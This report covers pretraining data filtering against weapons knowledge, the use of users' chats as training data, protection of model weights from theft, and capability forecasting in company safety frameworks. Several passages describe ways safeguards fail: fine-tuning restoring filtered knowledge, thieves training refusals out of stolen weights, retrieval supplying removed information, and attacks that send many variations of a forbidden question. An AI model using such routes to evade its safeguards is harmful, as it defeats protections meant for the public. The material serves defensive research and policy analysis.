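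A worked example shows why the second stage is useful. Suppose a developer has a million documents, and 5,000 of them are about the dangerous topic. In the study, the word screen flagged 8.4 percent of web documents, and in a separate test it caught 98 percent of the relevant ones. At those rates it would flag 84,000 documents, of which 4,900 would be relevant and 79,100 harmless. Suppose also that the classifier is right about 95 percent of the documents of each kind. (The 5,000 and the 95 percent are invented for the example.)

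| | Word screen alone | Word screen and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous documents removed | 4,900 | 4,655 |
| Dangerous documents missed | 100 | 345 |
| Harmless documents removed | 79,100 | 3,955 |

The classifier saves about 75,000 harmless documents from removal but lets through an additional 245 dangerous ones. Although it is right 95 percent of the time, nearly half of what the filter removes is still harmless, because far more harmless documents than dangerous ones reach the classifier.

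Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous material but also removes more harmless material. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they discarded any flagged document that the classifier rated as more than about 1 percent likely to be on the topic. This removed 5 percent of all documents in the last phase of training. A threshold of 50 percent would have removed 2 percent.

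The documents that a filter removes by mistake are mostly ordinary science, and removing too many could leave a model worse at helping a biology student or a vaccine researcher. Even a small number of dangerous documents left in the data may matter, since a large model can learn from a few examples.

### What *Deep Ignorance* found

The researchers trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers replaced the removed documents, so every model trained on the same amount of text. The strictest filter, which used only the word screen, removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in the final phase.

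To measure dangerous knowledge, they used an existing exam on biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. Multiple-choice exams are easy to game. Three other models all answered about a third of the questions correctly without seeing the question, just from the four options, so the researchers dropped those questions. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either version. These are the scores, in percent:

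| Filter | Dangerous topic, options shown | Dangerous topic, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word screen throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word screen, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but they kept 50 to 58 percent of the unfiltered model's lead over chance when the options were shown. This may be because some questions still gave clues to the answer.

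Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The apparent improvement in the third row comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering makes a model better. EleutherAI's plain-language account, *Deep Ignorance*, says the results led the team to see removing too little as a more common problem than removing too much. However, four general tests would probably miss a loss in a narrow specialty, and the researchers acknowledge that the filter may have effects that standard tests do not detect.

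The researchers then trained the models further on papers about the removed topic, to see whether the knowledge would come back. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one, and they withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly weakened the other safeguards. The researchers describe this as resistance and do not expect a filter to stop someone with plenty of good data on the topic from restoring the knowledge.

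### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month, on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a 33 percent reduction in harmful knowledge with no significant drop in ordinary abilities. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, and guessing would score 25, so filtering removed about a third of the model's small lead over guessing. The result is encouraging, but a test on a model that starts so close to chance shows little about how filtering would affect a far more capable one.

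Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the most accurate classifier on AI-written test documents. It was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the team used a much smaller classifier first and had Claude check the documents it flagged. Models trained on data from this two-step filter scored slightly higher on the harmful exam than models trained on unfiltered data, although the filter was meant to lower that score. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked better. The team suspects that real web pages differed too much from the test documents, which is a good reason to judge a filter by testing models trained on the data it keeps.

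### Newer work

Both teams removed whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead, so a long article could stay in the dataset without its one problematic paragraph. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it without damaging the model's knowledge of related biology. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30.

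Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which suggests that it may be more useful on commercial models than on the small ones researchers can afford. Rathi and Radford also found that an inaccurate classifier can still work if the developer lowers the threshold for removing text and has enough computing power to make up for the extra text lost.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results on durability in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Removing viral proteins from the training data of these models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, made them worse on viral proteins and left the rest of their performance largely intact. The effect was again larger in bigger models. But a modest amount of further training on the removed data restored the lost performance. Bigger models needed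 more of this training, though still not much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues also argue that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would be easy to undo for someone who already had suitable data. A filter therefore protects best against people who cannot easily get the data it removed. The two teams disagree less than their main results suggest, because O'Brien and colleagues had expected getting the data to be the hard part.

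Filtering also gives every user the same model, including the scientists who need the missing knowledge. Anthropic's post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason and describes a method, developed with the research company AE Studio, that confines each sensitive subject to its own removable part of the model. The developer can delete the virology part for the public and keep it for a vetted laboratory. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a part worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. A related technique can do better than filtering when the data labels are unreliable, according to the survey of earlier work in *DETER* (2026).

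### Material supplied at run time

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if that information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude to help write 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. Chatbots that search the web routinely add text to their own prompts, so they can obtain filtered information this way.

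The researchers point out that anyone with such a search tool could find the text without the model. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model might still explain a paper that its reader could not follow. They also see an advantage for companies that keep their model weights private. These companies could train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a library of sensitive papers.

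The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Models trained on text without insults and other toxic content have sometimes been easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up rudeness from almost anywhere in its training data, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents.

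### What companies disclose about their filters

Several companies say they filter their pretraining data for safety. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's documentation for the open-weight model it released in August 2025 mentions removing hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But when EleutherAI looked at such statements that month, it found none that described the method, the amount of data removed or the measured effect. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

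A year later, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the subject in one short paragraph, without figures. Beam's developer removed duplicates, explicit content and sensitive personal information, and plans to add detection for "individual harms".

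## Users' conversations as training data

Users' conversations give a company with a popular chatbot training text that its competitors cannot crawl. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so these conversations can be far more private than most web pages in a training set.

### One message, from storage to deletion

Suppose a woman with a personal account tells a chatbot about a rash. She mentions that she drives the school bus in a small town and has just started a new medicine. The company stores the message with her account so that she can return to it. The retention period, which is how long a company keeps data, often lasts until the user deletes the conversation if it is an ordinary chat.

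Software may check chats for signs of misuse, and a person may read those it flags. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors open chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models.

A setting determines whether an AI company may train on a user's conversations. An opt-in rule requires the user's agreement first, while an opt-out rule allows training until the user objects. Most people never change a default, so the choice of rule largely determines how many conversations the company can train on.

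Before training, the company may de-identify the chat by removing or masking whatever points to a particular person. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes software that separates a chat from the user's ID, such as an email address, and tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. Separating the chat from the woman's account would leave the bus, the town and the medicine in the text, and a neighbour might still recognise her.

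If a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their history immediately, and both Anthropic and OpenAI promise to erase it from their systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. Deletion does not undo training, and according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the data stays in models the company has already trained and in training runs already under way.

### Six companies' privacy policies

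*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, compares the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers collected 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, including each company's main privacy policy, the narrower policies it linked to, and help pages that a user could reach from the chatbot. They labelled passages by topic, such as retention, human review and children's data, and a second team member checked each person's labels. They took most of their categories from California's consumer privacy law and added some for AI training.

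They concluded that all six companies train on users' chats by default, but the evidence is weaker for Anthropic and Amazon. Anthropic still had an opt-in rule in May 2025, but the team counted the company because it announced a change before the study came out. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice in the company's Nova chatbot, which warned that Amazon may keep interactions to improve its services, "including AI models".

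The policies left many practices unspecified. The researchers tabulated whether each company trains on eight kinds of data, including chats, uploaded documents and licensed text. Of the 48 entries, 22 are "Not Specified", including all eight of Amazon's. Only Microsoft described removing specific details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. No company made clear when, or whether, it separates stored chats from users' identities. This matters in practice because contract workers reviewing chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one user.

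King and colleagues also found that four of the companies appear to train on children's chats. They inferred this for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because these companies accept users from the age of 13 and do not mention treating teenagers differently. Google, the fourth, asks teenagers to opt in.

Some details in the study conflict. Google may train on images users upload according to the text, but the table lists "No" for the same question. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any single entry. The researchers had trouble reconciling the source documents, and OpenAI's rules alone were spread over six.

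### Anthropic's new terms in 2025

In late August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would begin training on consumer chats unless users declined. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to choose, after which they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. New users choose when they sign up. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions on those accounts, but not business, government or education customers.

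| | Earlier terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of chats in training | Only if the user switches it on | Unless the user switches it off |
| Retention if the user does not allow training | 30 days | 30 days |
| Retention if the user allows training | 10 years | 5 years |
| Feedback, such as a thumbs-up | 10 years | 5 years |
| Chats flagged by safety software | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years |

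The 10-year figures come from an older Anthropic help page, *How long do you store personal data?*, and applied to users who had opted in or sent feedback. The new terms halved the retention period for those users but raised it from 30 days to five years for anyone who had never changed the setting and now left it on. The 30 days appear to start when a user deletes a chat, because Anthropic's current help page describes deletion that way. The new terms applied only to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed.

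Anthropic presented the change as a choice for users, and everyone had to answer, which is fairer than a default hidden in a menu. But according to aggregoctt's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (2025), the pop-up had a large "Accept" button with the training switch below it in smaller print, already set to "On", so a user who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to the training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed the new arrangement as opt-out, which seems right.

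### The terms in late 2026

Anthropic's help pages, OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* set out the current terms for personal accounts:

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training setting | The user chooses at sign-up | On by default | Training allowed while "Keep activity" is on |
| Retention of ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them, and up to 5 years, de-identified, in training data | Until the user deletes them | 18 months, which the user can change |
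| What may survive deletion | Flagged chats, for up to 2 years | Chats that OpenAI has already de-identified | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to 3 years |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Not used to improve Claude | Not used in training, kept for up to 30 days | Not used in training, kept for 72 hours |

Companies may still collect or use some conversations after a user switches training off. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. It may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, whatever the user's setting, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. Google collects the last 24 hours of a user's chats along with any feedback they submit. Anthropic may still use flagged conversations to improve its safety models, according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*.

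Opting out of training removes more features in Gemini than in ChatGPT. ChatGPT users can turn training off and keep their chat history. In Gemini, the setting that permits training is "Keep activity", and turning it off also stops new chats from appearing in the user's history and disconnects some apps, including Google Workspace, which Gemini needs to search the user's email.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default, and some of these customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the company does not store their prompts or the replies. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models and began keeping the data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, become visible only when software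 compares many requests.

Banks, healthcare providers and law firms found it hard to use the models under Anthropic's data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that less than three months later, Anthropic again gave eligible customers zero retention, for its new Fable 5.1 model. Anthropic is also developing a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. The reversal did not benefit consumers, who never had a zero-retention option.

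### Why companies want the chats, and the case against

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* argues that training on real conversations makes models more accurate, more capable and safer. Anthropic says chats also help its safety systems catch harmful content and flag fewer harmless conversations. Both arguments are plausible, since a company is unlikely to think of every way people misuse or misunderstand a chatbot. Developers also have a commercial motive. King and colleagues note that they have already scraped as much English text from the web as they can, which makes their own customers an attractive source of more.

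Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a figure for how much training on users' chats improves its models, so users cannot weigh the benefit against the risk. Anthropic became a leading developer while it still trained on chats only if users opted in, which suggests that chats are useful but not essential.

The main privacy objection is about consent. King and colleagues doubt that people understand what they agree to when they leave a default in place, and children cannot legally consent. They accuse OpenAI of playing on users' guilt by naming its setting "Improve the model for everyone". The accusation may be a little harsh, but the name refers only to the benefit.

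They also object to long storage, because a large archive of intimate conversations attracts hackers, litigants and police. They recommend that companies filter personal details out of chats by default and ask users to opt in to training. An opt-in rule would largely resolve the consent problem, though companies would get far fewer chats. It would do less to limit storage, because companies also keep chats so that users can reread them.

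### How a court suspended OpenAI's deletions

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training on their articles without permission. They worried that OpenAI was deleting ChatGPT logs that could show how often the chatbot reproduces those articles. At a hearing on 22 January 2025, the court refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete, according to Law360's *OpenAI*.

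On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on (Wang, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, 2025). The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused within days.

In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), wrote that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business software built on OpenAI's models, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. Customers with zero retention agreements were also unaffected, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

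OpenAI objected to the order on 3 June, arguing that it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598*, 2025). Judge Wang had already told the parties that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

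OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, so it could resume its normal deletions. But it still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs*. In October, Lightcap described these logs as limited data from April to September that only a small legal and security team could access. If the woman with the rash had deleted her chat in June 2025, OpenAI would normally have erased it by the end of July, but a copy could still have been among the saved logs that autumn.

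The publishers also wanted to read users' chats, and on 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a de-identified sample of 20 million logs, under a protective order that restricts their use. She rejected OpenAI's offer to search the logs and hand over only conversations involving the publishers' work, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The sample is a tiny fraction of OpenAI's archive, which Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) puts at tens of billions of logs.

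That number weakens OpenAI's position as a defender of privacy, since a court can only order a company to preserve data it has stored. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Government (*OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*) that companies that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with".

Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked the court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI. They alleged that it had deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's replies for their articles. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*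 (2026).

OpenAI's deletion policy has an exception for legal requirements, so keeping the chats did not break its written promise. Anthropic and Google have similar exceptions.

### What an outsider can check

Anyone can check the wording of the terms. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms and recorded Anthropic's new policy within days. Even so, Wheeler gives the policy's effective date as 25 September, while Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* gives 28 September, which the company later moved to 8 October. Default settings are also easy to confirm by opening a new account. A ChatGPT user can request a copy of her data, but the copy presumably leaves out anything OpenAI has already separated from her account.

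What happens on the servers is much harder to verify. Users have only the company's word that it erases deleted chats within 30 days, keeps opted-out chats out of training and limits which employees can read conversations. The EU requires providers to disclose in their training-data summaries whether they trained on users' conversations, but this too is the company's own statement. A user could plant an odd sentence in a chat and see whether a later model recites it, but as with other training data, a failure to recite it would be almost no evidence that the chat was kept out of training.

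Outside researchers can partly test de-identification. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and masks names, phone numbers and other personal information in training data. OpenAI released a tool of that name on 22 April 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *OpenAI's New Privacy Filter* (2026). Researchers can now run it on sample chats and count the personal details it misses, but they cannot see which chats OpenAI filters with it before training.

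## Protecting model weights from theft

A company's rules about who may read users' chats and most safeguards on its models apply only on servers it controls. Someone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere without either.

### Why safeguards do not survive a theft

When someone uses Claude through Anthropic's website, every question and reply passes through computers that the company controls. Software there can block a request for help with a biological weapon, other software searches later for attempts that the first missed, and the company can close the account. This software is separate from the weights, so a thief gets the model without it, and the company can't see what anyone asks the stolen copy.

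Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why securing model weights matters for preventing chemical and biological attacks, the misuse that worries the company most. Experts told Anthropic that AI would contribute to such attacks mainly by helping with long processes, over many exchanges. Someone seeking this help on Anthropic's servers would have to get past the screening repeatedly, while someone who stole the weights could ask as many questions as necessary without being screened.

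Refusals that the company trained into the model come with the weights, but a thief can remove them with further training. The effects of filtering the pretraining data are harder to undo. The company can't update a stolen copy or get it back.

The danger of theft varies by model. A thief needs expensive hardware to run a very large model, and gains little from stealing one if a free model is nearly as good. The case for heavy security is therefore strongest for the few models that are much more capable than any that people can download.

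### RAND's five security levels

How much security is enough depends on who is trying to get in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND and a security company, defines five levels by the strongest attacker that a system should withstand:

| Level | Attacks the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals |
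| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the world's leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations |

SL4 and SL5 involve the same attackers, but at SL5 a government has made the company a priority rather than one target among many, and will spend accordingly. RAND's researchers judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements published in May 2026, describes these attackers as having expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art".

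The RAND report also identifies 38 kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report then recommends measures for each security level. But adopting every recommended measure does not show that a company would withstand the attackers those measures are meant to stop. Simulated attacks are better evidence, though a government agency with secret methods is hard to simulate.

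The techniques and design knowledge behind AI models also need protection, because a competitor with that knowledge and enough computing power could train a similar model without stealing the weights. A later RAND report applies the five levels to this knowledge, which is much harder to contain than the weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

### Two-person approval at Anthropic

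Anthropic has its own scale of precautions, called AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, which covers a similar but not identical set of attackers. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic science education make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It had not established that the model needed the extra protection.

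ASL-3 has two halves, one on misuse by customers and one on security. The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In its announcement, Anthropic mentions more than 100 security controls and writes that many of them follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations.

One such control is two-person approval. An employee who needs access to the weights goes through four steps:

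1. The employee logs in with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person approves it at the time.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

If access to model weights requires a colleague's approval, an intruder who takes over one employee's account still lacks that approval. This protection depends on the colleague reviewing each request carefully, and someone busy may approve a request from a familiar name without reading the reason.

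Other controls protect the routes to the weights. Staff laptops run only approved software, and some changes to sensitive code need extra reviewers. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to use decoys, including fake model weights, to detect intruders. When Anthropic activated the standard, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range expected under the standard.

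### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model weights, a control it considers less common than its others. Because the weights are so large, the limit makes stealing them slower.

Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters and each takes up two bytes. The weights then fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second needs 8,000 seconds to send them. Slower connections take proportionately longer:

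| Limit on outgoing data | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

An intruder could steal the whole file overnight at the fastest transfer speed, but would need three months at the slowest, which would give security staff time to notice the unusual flow of data and block it. Limiting the transfer speed helps even when an intruder has already defeated the other defences.

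By comparison, a 300-word chatbot reply is only about 1,800 bytes of plain text, so a terabyte equals some 550 million replies, and a one-megabit connection could carry about 70 per second. A service with hundreds of millions of users needs far more capacity than that, and engineers have other large files to move. The company therefore has to learn which data flows are legitimate before it can set a tight limit. Anthropic found that doing this also improved its ability to detect and respond to intruders.

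In May 2025 Anthropic described these limits as preliminary. It expected to lower them until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult, and thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. Its report does not give the limit, so readers outside the company cannot tell which row of the table applies.

Such limits also protect only the copies inside the data centre. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights and expects companies to scale back this practice.

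### The attackers that ASL-3 excludes

The security standard covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, because Anthropic expects the model to add little to these attackers' ability to do harm. That is plausible for weapons, since a government with a weapons programme already employs specialists, but less convincing for a government that wants a powerful model for espionage or its own industry.

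The standard also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. An engineer who works with the weights every day is therefore outside its scope. The standard does cover theft by "basic" insiders, such as office managers, who have no standing access and cannot request temporary access.

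Anthropic added this exclusion eight days before ASL-3 took effect. According to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision, which is hard to accept because the standard no longer covers the people best placed to take the weights. ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3 does. Two-person approval should still obstruct an engineer acting alone, so the company may be better protected in practice than its standard requires.

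### What changed in the 2026 policy

ASL-3 belongs to Anthropic's safety framework, which the company rewrote in February 2026. Under the old version, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has these entries on security:

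| If a model can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
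| fully automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work that AI checks for threats | Security roughly at SL4, and protection against insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive |

The last row became relevant within months. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in autumn 2026 that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The company recommends security at about SL4 for such models. But it "cannot commit" to following its recommendations unilaterally, and promises to stay in line with them only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

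Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops to improve its protections while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. The argument has some force for theft, because thieves can target the worst-guarded of several equally capable models. It is weaker when one company is ahead. If Anthropic has the most capable model, the danger from a theft depends mostly on Anthropic's own security, and a competitor's poor security is no reason not to improve it.

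The logs in the last row are partly for monitoring AI systems. The policy counts these systems as insiders, along with employees, because the company's own models now do much of its work.

### What EU and Californian law require

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The safety and security chapter of the voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It must then take measures to meet that goal, including strict control over access to the weights and regular security reviews by independent third parties.

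The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would have no reason to prefer it. The company must report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, to the Commission's AI Office within five days of learning of it.

Anthropic has signed the code, which refers to insiders without an exception like the one in ASL-3. The two documents need not conflict, because Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its own policy. Someone who reads only the policy could still misunderstand the company's obligations to regulators.

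California's SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A large developer's framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by outsiders or insiders, but even SL2 security would comply if the company described it honestly. The reporting duty is also narrower than the EU code's. The law as the legislature passed it in 2025 counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that discovered a theft before anyone was harmed would not have to report it under that clause.

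### What outsiders can see

Most of the public evidence about weight security comes from companies' own statements. Some secrecy is justified because a precise account of the defences would help attackers, so SB 53 lets companies redact details. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives fuller documents than the public does.

Outsiders cannot lawfully test a company's defences against weight theft without its permission, whereas anyone can test a watermark. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that the defences work, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the company may never notice. Researchers who score companies on weight security depend largely on what the companies publish.

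Anthropic holds several security certificates that required outside audits, including one for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The certificates confirm that the company runs an organised security programme, but they are not designed to show which of the types of attacker RAND describes it could withstand. Anthropic also had outsiders audit the early design of its ASL-3 controls, and says they suggested important improvements. It hires specialists to simulate attacks. These tests come closest to measuring whether the defences work, but Anthropic's report on ASL-3 does not include their results.

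Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further. According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), he proposes that auditors use simulated cyberattacks to check how well companies protect their weights. He also wants independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" to every leading AI company. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture this kind of access. If such evaluators could examine the security controls and publish their findings, outsiders would no longer have to rely on the company's description.

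### The training run that Anthropic delayed

Amodei made these proposals on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Amodei, 2026). The main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard for the next generation of models "than we had at that time".

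A company has to guard the weights from the first days of training, long before customers see the model. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models because it wants to improve the software that detects misuse, which would not protect the weights from theft.

The essay describes some of the security work. Constantin reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but we can't judge how much safer the weights are without knowing how serious those issues were. According to Deutscher, the company is also replacing some outside software with its own code so that attackers can get in through fewer suppliers. It is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens who moved earlier. OpenAI said the same day that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

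Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the pretraining delay. Amodei expects this research to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to a footnote quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). He may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in its model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because research continues while the big training run is on hold.

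The group expects more from another step in the essay, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on improving future ones. The group's modeling suggests that continuing this wait as AI took over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

These forecasts are about how soon dangerous capabilities arrive, whereas Anthropic said it aimed to protect its next model better. A six-week pause could be worthwhile for security even if it barely slowed AI development. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had meaningfully paused at all, since it might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to use the time for their later training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false announcement. That is a reasonable point about whether the pause is real, but an employee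 would have much more trouble showing that six weeks of work had made the weights hard enough to steal.

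## Capability forecasts in company safety frameworks

Anthropic delayed its next training run partly because it wanted better security first. Misuse filters and tighter access to the weights take months to build, so a company has to start on them well before it has a model that needs them. Any safety framework that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities therefore depends on a forecast of when a model will have those capabilities, even if nobody writes it down.

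A modest error in the forecast can eliminate most of the time a company thinks it has before it must start building safeguards. Suppose its best model is 20 points below the dangerous level on a capability index, and the safeguards take nine months to build. If scores rise by 10 points a year, the model will reach that level in 24 months, so the company can wait 15 months before starting. If scores rise 1.9 times as fast, the model will reach it in less than 13 months, and the company must start within four.

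The 20 points and nine months in the example are invented, but the change of pace is real. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on the group's own index rose 90 percent faster from April 2024 than before. In the example, a company relying on the older trend would have started about 11 months late.

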